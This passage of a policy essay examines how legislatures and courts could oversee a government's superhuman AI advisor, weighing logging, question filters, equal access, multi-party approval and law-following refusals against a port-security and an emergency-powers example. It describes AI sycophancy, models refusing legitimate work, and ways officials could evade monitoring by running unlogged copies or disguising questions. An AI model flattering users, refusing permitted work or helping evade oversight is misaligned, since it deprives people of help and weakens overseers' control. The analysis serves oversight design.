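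Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. The public did so in 45.1% of cases and the cadets in 44.4%, so the cadets were less gullible but about as likely to reject good advice. This error can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and Kahn and colleagues say its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

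The cadets seemed to pay attention to the right thing, which was how well the source had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that it was well tested, and whether it was human or AI made little difference. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may help, but they could not prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, although the statistical model adjusted for this. The public was also surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets.

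Looking at a picture of an aeroplane for a few seconds is also very different from having a long conversation with a persuasive advisor. The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024, which found that people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew a lot. A minister or committee member who has used a chatbot for a year may know only a little.

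A very accurate advisor could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right, so an official who had received 200 excellent answers might not examine the next one, even if it contained the first serious mistake.

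The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A committee employee with hundreds of the advisor's exchanges to read each day would be strongly tempted to accept a summary. The report also notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the system and how accountable people are for the result, so overseers might check more carefully if they had to answer for what they missed.

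An AI advisor may also agree too readily with the person it advises. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 participants discussed decisions with an AI, such as how to invest money or which public policies to support. Across 10,000 conversations and 30 kinds of decision, the AI framed its advice in a way that disproportionately favoured the participant's initial inclination. That alone does not show that people made worse decisions. But a president who already wanted to strike first might get a better argument for it, and could then tell Congress that the most capable analyst in the world agreed.

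None of these experiments tested judges or legislators, who would probably see the advice after the executive had already endorsed it. Judges and legislators already tend to defer to better-informed officials, and an advisor would give those officials another authority to cite. An overseer who could not consult the advisor independently would have little basis for disagreeing.

Overseers would be right to defer to a superhuman advisor on some questions. If it were much better than people at cryptography, a senator who disagreed with it about whether a cipher was safe would usually be wrong. But that skill would help much less in deciding whether the government should read the messages the cipher protects. That decision depends on what the law permits and what citizens will accept, and an overseer who left it to the advisor would be failing to do their job.

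### A record that human advisers do not leave

An AI advisor could in one respect be easier to oversee than a spying programme or a room full of aides, because its computer could store every question and answer, with the time and the user's name. The officials behind the CIA's assassination plots wrote little down. Forethought recommends that if a government does not share a powerful AI system with others, it should at least give the logs and transcripts to several trusted parties.

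Such a log could also reveal more about purpose than surveillance records do. The FBI's database shows the name an agent searched for and whatever reason the agent chose to write down. A question to an advisor often includes the reason, because people get better answers when they explain what they want. Inspectors with a stored copy of the same model could also ask the question again with one detail changed, such as a politician's party.

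Officials who know about a log may hold their most sensitive conversations elsewhere. But they would then have to do without the advisor's help, which is a serious disadvantage if the advisor is as good as assumed here. People also forget that a machine is recording them. Nixon had ordered the taping system himself and still discussed the Watergate cover-up within range of the microphones.

Interpreting the log would be harder than keeping it. Forethought warns that planning to seize power can look like lawful work, such as lobbying, and that a pattern may emerge only over many sessions. The holder could also ask the advisor how to make questions look innocent. That request would be among the most incriminating entries in a complete log, so a careful holder would want to ask somewhere without one.

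An AI advisor would be easier to use without a record than most secret capabilities because it is software. Someone with access to its files could copy them and run the copy on other suitable computers with the recording switched off, whereas an agency could not quickly duplicate a spy satellite in secret. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many copies existed and where each one was running, as well as what the official log contained.

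## Proposals for overseeing the advisor, tested on two questions

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to oversee a government's own use of AI. Few had a question-answering advisor in mind, so this section follows two specific questions through each proposal.

Suppose an engineer at a federal agency asks, "How do we repair weaknesses in our port control systems?" The question is proper and possibly urgent. Ports rely on computers to run cranes and track containers, and a useful answer would describe each flaw in detail. But an attacker could also use that answer to shut a port down, and foreign ports that bought the same equipment would have the same flaws.

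Now suppose a White House aide asks, "Which lawful steps would leave the legislature least able to end emergency powers?" Under a 1976 law, an American president who declares a national emergency gains many special powers, and Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. An advisor might find ways to make that even harder, and politicians have already found at least one without AI. In March 2025 the House voted that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for certain resolutions to end an emergency. This kept members from forcing a vote on an emergency that President Trump had used to impose tariffs.

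Good oversight would let the engineer get an answer quickly and would stop the aide, or at least make sure someone outside the White House found out.

### Reporting risky uses to Congress

Ashley Deeks, who described the "double black box" of secrecy and unexplained AI, wants Congress to pass a framework statute, which sets general rules for a whole type of government activity. Her model is the covert action law, which requires the president to approve operations in writing and report them. According to Patel, Deeks's statute would restrict the executive's use of high-risk national security AI and ban AI from nuclear command and control. It would require reports like those for covert action and risky cyber operations. It would also require notice to Congress of certain decisions about AI, similar to the notice a president must give within 48 hours of putting troops into hostilities.

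Deeks argues in a Just Security essay that if Congress cannot agree on a framework, it should at least require the executive to report how it uses AI for national security. She also wants the executive to create its own process for reviewing high-risk tools, modelled on the reviews Presidents Obama and Biden established for targeted killings. Government lawyers would then consider early on whether to use a tool at all.

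The committees already have secure rooms, cleared staff and decades of practice with such reports, so Congress would not have to invent much. Patel's main objection is that notification laws presume "a discrete set of identifiable actions". A missile strike happens at a particular time and place, but an AI system that supports a military headquarters may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide which outputs it wanted reported. Patel also asks whether legislators would need case studies or simulations to understand such a system, and whether they and their staff could evaluate the material.

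Her objection applies even more strongly to an advisor. An aide might ask forty questions in an afternoon, moving gradually from the history of emergency powers to ways of keeping them, and no single question would be the moment of decision. Congress could require notice of certain subjects instead of certain actions, such as whenever an official asked about limiting the powers of Congress or the courts. But officials would decide for themselves whether a question fell within the subject, much as agencies now decide which of their activities are significant.

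The port question would probably count as high-risk under Deeks's statute because it concerns flaws in critical infrastructure. If the law required only a later report, the engineer could start work at once and the committee would be told afterward. Requiring signed approval for every high-risk use would leave the ports exposed while the engineer waited. The emergency question would probably go unreported, because it concerns domestic politics and the steps that followed might be only a delayed report and a well-timed declaration.

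Patel would also build on an October 2024 presidential memorandum that told agencies to list each year the national security AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety. She suggests publishing unclassified summaries of these lists. A list could usefully reveal that an advisor existed and what it was for, but it would not include anyone's questions.

### Committees and staff who understand AI

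Deeks also proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a subcommittee for national security and a permanent staff that would serve as an in-house think tank. The idea gained support in November 2026, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. John Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become Senate majority leader, and called for considering a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella (2026)).

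These newer proposals are mainly about companies. Hickenlooper wants rules that hold AI firms accountable. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that also backs a joint committee, is concerned with AI that automates AI research. A committee set up for those purposes might never examine the White House's own system. To do so, it would need a clear mandate and access to classified files, and the existing intelligence committees might not want to share theirs. The new committee could also come to champion AI, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy championed reactors.

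Van Hollen would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports this. It also recommends technical fellowships, custom AI tools for legislators and judges, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office to audit AI in national security agencies.

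Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes the most detailed case for giving overseers AI. Caputo, a law professor, argues that courts and Congress have often checked only an agency's procedures because they could not follow its technical reasoning. AI could translate that reasoning into plain language, identify the assumptions it depends on and search huge files with little effort.

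Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records each AI system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. An update that substantially changed how a system applied a rule would count as changing the rule, so the agency would have to go through a new procedure. Under what he calls "deference to audit", judges would defer more to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

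A dossier would help with the ports because a congressional engineer could see which version of the advisor had recommended a repair and whether anyone had tested that version on industrial software. The engineer could then check the repair itself.

Caputo's scheme would do little about the emergency question. It extends the administrative record, the file an agency compiles to justify a regulation or similar decision, and an aide's private planning produces no such file. An audit for accuracy wouldn't help either, because a correct answer about how to weaken Congress would pass.

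Technical staff with a good AI system of their own might still notice the results. They could compare a new presidential order, a change in reporting dates and a proposed House rule, then warn members that the three together would make an emergency harder to end. But the staff would be guessing about intent, and members would stop listening after several false alarms over coincidences.

### Keeping the questions

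A proposal from Forethought addresses the lack of evidence more directly. Agencies would log their use of AI comprehensively, and the law would treat the logs as federal records, so officials could not simply destroy embarrassing ones. Software would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, ideally something like the FISA court or a congressional committee. For an advisor, the software would also have to examine what people asked it.

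At present, the supplier often cannot provide a second copy of those records. Forethought notes that government contracts frequently require "zero data retention", so the company keeps none of the exchanges. This protects secrets from a breach at the company, but it leaves the government as the only possible keeper of the log.

The term "federal records" creates another gap because federal records law mainly covers agencies. The files of the president and close aides come under the Presidential Records Act, which the administration is contesting. A rule that covered only agencies would preserve the engineer's question about ports but could omit the White House aide's question about emergency powers. Congress would have to cover the White House expressly and should expect a dispute over executive privilege.

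Which questions were flagged would also depend on what the software looked for. A filter for detecting cyberattacks would probably flag the port question, since engineers and attackers both ask about weaknesses. A reviewer could clear the question within minutes, and if the flag did not delay the answer, the engineer might never notice. But another office would then have a description of the flaws in its files, where a spy might find it.

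A filter for crimes would miss the emergency question, because the aide asked for lawful steps. A filter for attempts to weaken Congress should catch the question when it is worded plainly. But the aide could learn much the same thing by asking for a comparison of countries where legislatures had failed to end emergencies, with reasons for each failure.

In its earlier paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommended that reviewers consider each user's role and duties. That would help here, because a comparison of failed legislatures is ordinary work for a State Department historian but looks more suspicious if the president's chief political strategist requests it a month before an emergency declaration.

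### How many improper questions would reviewers find?

A simple calculation shows what a filter could add. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how often officials would misuse an advisor.

Suppose officials ask 10,000 questions a year and five of them are improper. Reviewers read 200 chosen at random and recognize every improper question they see. Each improper question has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all five is about 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90%. The reviewers therefore have about a 10% chance of catching at least one.

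Now suppose a filter flags 80% of improper questions and 2% of proper ones. On average it flags four improper questions and about 200 proper ones, so the reviewers have about 204 to read, almost the same workload as before. Assume they recognize only 30% of the improper questions they read. The chance of catching any particular improper question is then 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, and the chance of catching at least one of the five is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%.

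| How reviewers choose what to read | Number read | Share of improper questions they recognize | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 100% | 10% |
| At random | 200 | 30% | 3% |
| With the filter | 204 | 30% | 75% |
| With the filter, after officials learn to disguise questions so that it flags only 10% of improper ones | 200 | 30% | 14% |
| Any method, if officials keep the improper questions out of the log | Any | Any | 0% |

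The 75% figure is somewhat high because it assumes that the five questions are independent. If one aide wrote all five in the same style, the filter and the reviewers might catch all of them or none, and the chance of catching at least one would fall towards 24%. Even if the questions were independent, reviewers would recognize only 1.2 of the five on average. That could still deter an official who feared exposure, and one discovery might lead investigators to the rest.

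Reviewers would also condemn some proper questions. If they did this to 1% of the proper questions they read, they would accuse two innocent officials a year, more than the average number of guilty ones they caught. They would need a fair way to hear an official's explanation before anyone lost a job.

The workload would grow with the number of questions. At 10,000 questions a day, the same filter would flag about 200 proper ones daily, or 73,000 a year. A small committee staff could not read them all carefully, so it would need a much more selective filter, which would miss more improper questions.

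If the aide consults an unrecorded copy of the advisor, the question never enters the log, so neither a filter nor additional congressional reviewers could find it there. The paper on coups suggests giving access to unrestricted models only through software that records their use. It also suggests that, after training, a model be given a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. Inspectors could use the fingerprint to detect tampering, but not to discover a second copy.

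### The same advisor for the opposition

A legislature could also protect itself by consulting the advisor. Under equal access, overseers could use the same advisor as the holder, at the same strength. Forethought's coup paper recommends sharing strategic capabilities widely in most cases. Where public release would be too dangerous, it recommends sharing them with several groups, including auditors, representatives of all political parties and foreign governments. Few national security officials would accept sharing them with foreign governments.

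Equal access could reduce the harm from the aide's emergency question even if no one found out about it. An opposition leader could ask how a president might make an emergency harder to end and what Congress should do beforehand. The answer would probably cover many of the same steps as the aide's. Legislators could then change their rules, prepare a resolution or warn the public without having to prove that the president meant any harm.

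But legislators with good advice can still lack the votes to win. The House minority in March 2025 could understand the rule about calendar days without an AI, and it lost anyway. A president would also have secret information that legislators lacked and could usually act first. A majority leader in Congress could misuse the advisor too, perhaps by asking how to prevent the minority from ever forcing a vote.

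The main objection to equal access is that more users mean more chances for leaks and misuse. A legislator who could ask anything could obtain a list of weaknesses in every American port, and so could a spy in that legislator's office. Forethought would therefore give cyber capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. Under that rule, the engineer could get help with the ports, while opposition members could ask only about constitutional strategy.

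A general-purpose advisor may be hard to divide so neatly. Someone would have to decide which questions legislators could ask, and if the executive decided, it could classify questions about emergency powers as security matters. It could also give Congress an older model or less computing time. Auditors could use a fingerprint to confirm that both branches had the same model, but they would have to check the computing time separately. Legislators would also need their own secure connection, because an executive that controls the computers could search their files, as the CIA did with the Senate's.

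### Approval from several people

Another proposal would require one or more colleagues to approve an official's sensitive question before the advisor answered it. This extends an idea in Forethought's coup paper, which suggests requiring "multi-party permissions" before anyone can use a model without its usual restrictions.

This would bring back some of the people the advisor might otherwise replace. Forethought's later article says that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, probably preventing a greater catastrophe. An aide who has to show a question to two other people may also be too embarrassed to ask it.

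The rule's effectiveness depends heavily on who the approvers are. Three loyal White House aides could quickly approve the emergency question, and the rule would add little except two more possible witnesses. If the opposition chose one of the approvers, the aide would probably never submit the question and look for another way to get the answer.

The definition of "sensitive" matters just as much. A list that focused on weapons, hacking and dangerous biology would send the engineer's question to the panel and let the aide's go straight to the advisor. Congress could add questions about elections and the powers of other branches to the list. It could also let engineers ask urgent defensive questions immediately and have the panel review them within a few days, as British judges do with emergency warrants. An attacker inside the agency might abuse that exception, because advice on securing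 a port can reveal the same flaws as advice on attacking one.

A more manageable version would have the panel approve a few large decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might safely run a single project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject important steps, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions.

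Her board would not normally see either question, though it might set rules for both. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could also probably dismiss the members of a board with binding power over a government project, even just before they voted on a system that the White House wanted.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel for technical staff. A representative would argue a worker's case so that the worker could stay anonymous, and the process would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. She designed the channel for warnings about dangerous AI. If Congress extended it to political misuse, it would give a technician who saw the aide's question a better option than current whistleblower law, which excludes policy disagreements.

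### An advisor that refuses

Engineers could instead try to build the limits into the advisor. Forethought describes one such proposal, law-following AI, in which developers would train government systems to obey the law and not just their users' instructions. Its supporters still have to work out which laws the systems should follow, how they should judge whether an act is probably illegal, and when the requirement should apply.

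This safeguard does not stop the emergency question, which is limited to lawful steps. The advisor would answer and leave out anything illegal, which could make the plan harder to challenge in court. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its model has the same weakness, because a request can be lawful and still be an attempt to escape a constitutional check.

Developers could train the advisor to follow a broader rule. Forethought suggests that government AI could at least refuse to help undermine the constitutional order, though it admits this would be hard to assess. Its coup paper also lists a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. An advisor trained on either rule might refuse the aide's question as worded, but it might also refuse a congressional lawyer who asked the same question to close the gaps in the law.

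The advisor could consider who was asking, but an aide could lie about that or borrow a colleague's account. It could also alert independent people to suspicious requests, and the coup paper calls this "AI whistleblowing". In doubtful cases, an alert would be better than a refusal because the lawyer would get an answer and could explain the request afterwards. Alerts would work only if the people receiving them did not answer to the president.

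Refusals could also do harm in the case of the ports. A cautious model might decline to list weaknesses in industrial software because attackers ask for the same thing, and Forethought warns that badly drawn rules could make models refuse too often. The harm would go beyond a few delayed repairs. If the advisor would not help protect a port, its holder would have a respectable reason to order engineers to remove all its refusals, including the ones that protected Congress.

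The table shows how the proposals would probably treat the two questions.

| Proposal | Repairing the ports | Keeping emergency powers |
|---|---|---|
| Framework statute | Congress gets a report; a signed approval for each use would cause delay | Missed unless the statute names the subject |
| Joint committee and technical staff | Staff can check the repair | Staff may notice the effects but not the question |
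| Log with automatic flags | Probably flagged, then quickly cleared | Plain wording caught; disguised wording often missed; unlogged questions never found |
| Equal access | Unaffected if cyber answers stay restricted | Not detected, but opponents can prepare |
| Several approvers | Delayed unless urgent repairs are exempt | Stopped only if the rule covers politics and an approver is independent |
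| Refusal of unlawful requests | Answered, unless the model is too cautious | Answered |
| Refusal to weaken constitutional checks | Answered | Refused as worded, along with some honest requests |

Several of these proposals sort questions by subject or legality, but both are poor guides to what the person asking intends, as with the engineer's alarming subject and the aide's legal request. Reviewers would learn more from who asked, what they asked next and what the government did afterwards, so a complete log would be more useful than a list of forbidden topics.

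### What the 2026 bills would cover

The best-known AI bills in Congress would regulate companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

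The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with support from both parties. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Its outline also includes incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

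As described, all three bills place their main duties on developers, so they would not require an official to report or justify asking either question. They might make the advisor more reliable, since evaluators could find a flaw before the government started using the advisor. But they would also give the executive more knowledge of private models and more power over them. If the commerce secretary blocked a model's public release while intelligence agencies kept using it, a law meant to protect the public would have helped give the government exclusive access. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the secretary to tell lawmakers whenever an agency used a blocked model.

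Other bills do restrict the government's own use of AI, but mostly in the military. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, would ban the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance (Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER*, 2026). Responsible Statecraft reports that it would also bar autonomous weapons from killing without appropriate human judgment. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made a similar proposal in June that aims to establish a clear chain of human accountability (Defense One, *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026).

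Neither bill would stop the aide, because asking for political advice is neither surveillance nor a launch, and the aide works for the White House, not the Defense Department. A military engineer could still ask about the ports under both bills.

Parts of these proposals may become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it one of the few bills that Congress must pass each year, and counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version for fiscal year 2026. Slotkin told NOTUS that including limits in the next bill's base text was a sign of agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). But the Senate committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.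 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, applies beyond the military and calls for accountability when the government adopts AI (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). It would also authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models.

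The closest existing rule to a check on an advisor is in the 2026 defence act. According to Lawfare, the act requires each intelligence agency to track how well its AI systems work and whether they are safe, accountable and lawful. Another section requires testing standards for common uses of AI. If the NSA ran the advisor, it would therefore have to assess the system, but it could judge whether the system was lawful in general without keeping a record of each question. Congress could add a logging requirement to the same section in next year's bill. It would still need separate language for the White House, where the aide asked about emergency powers.
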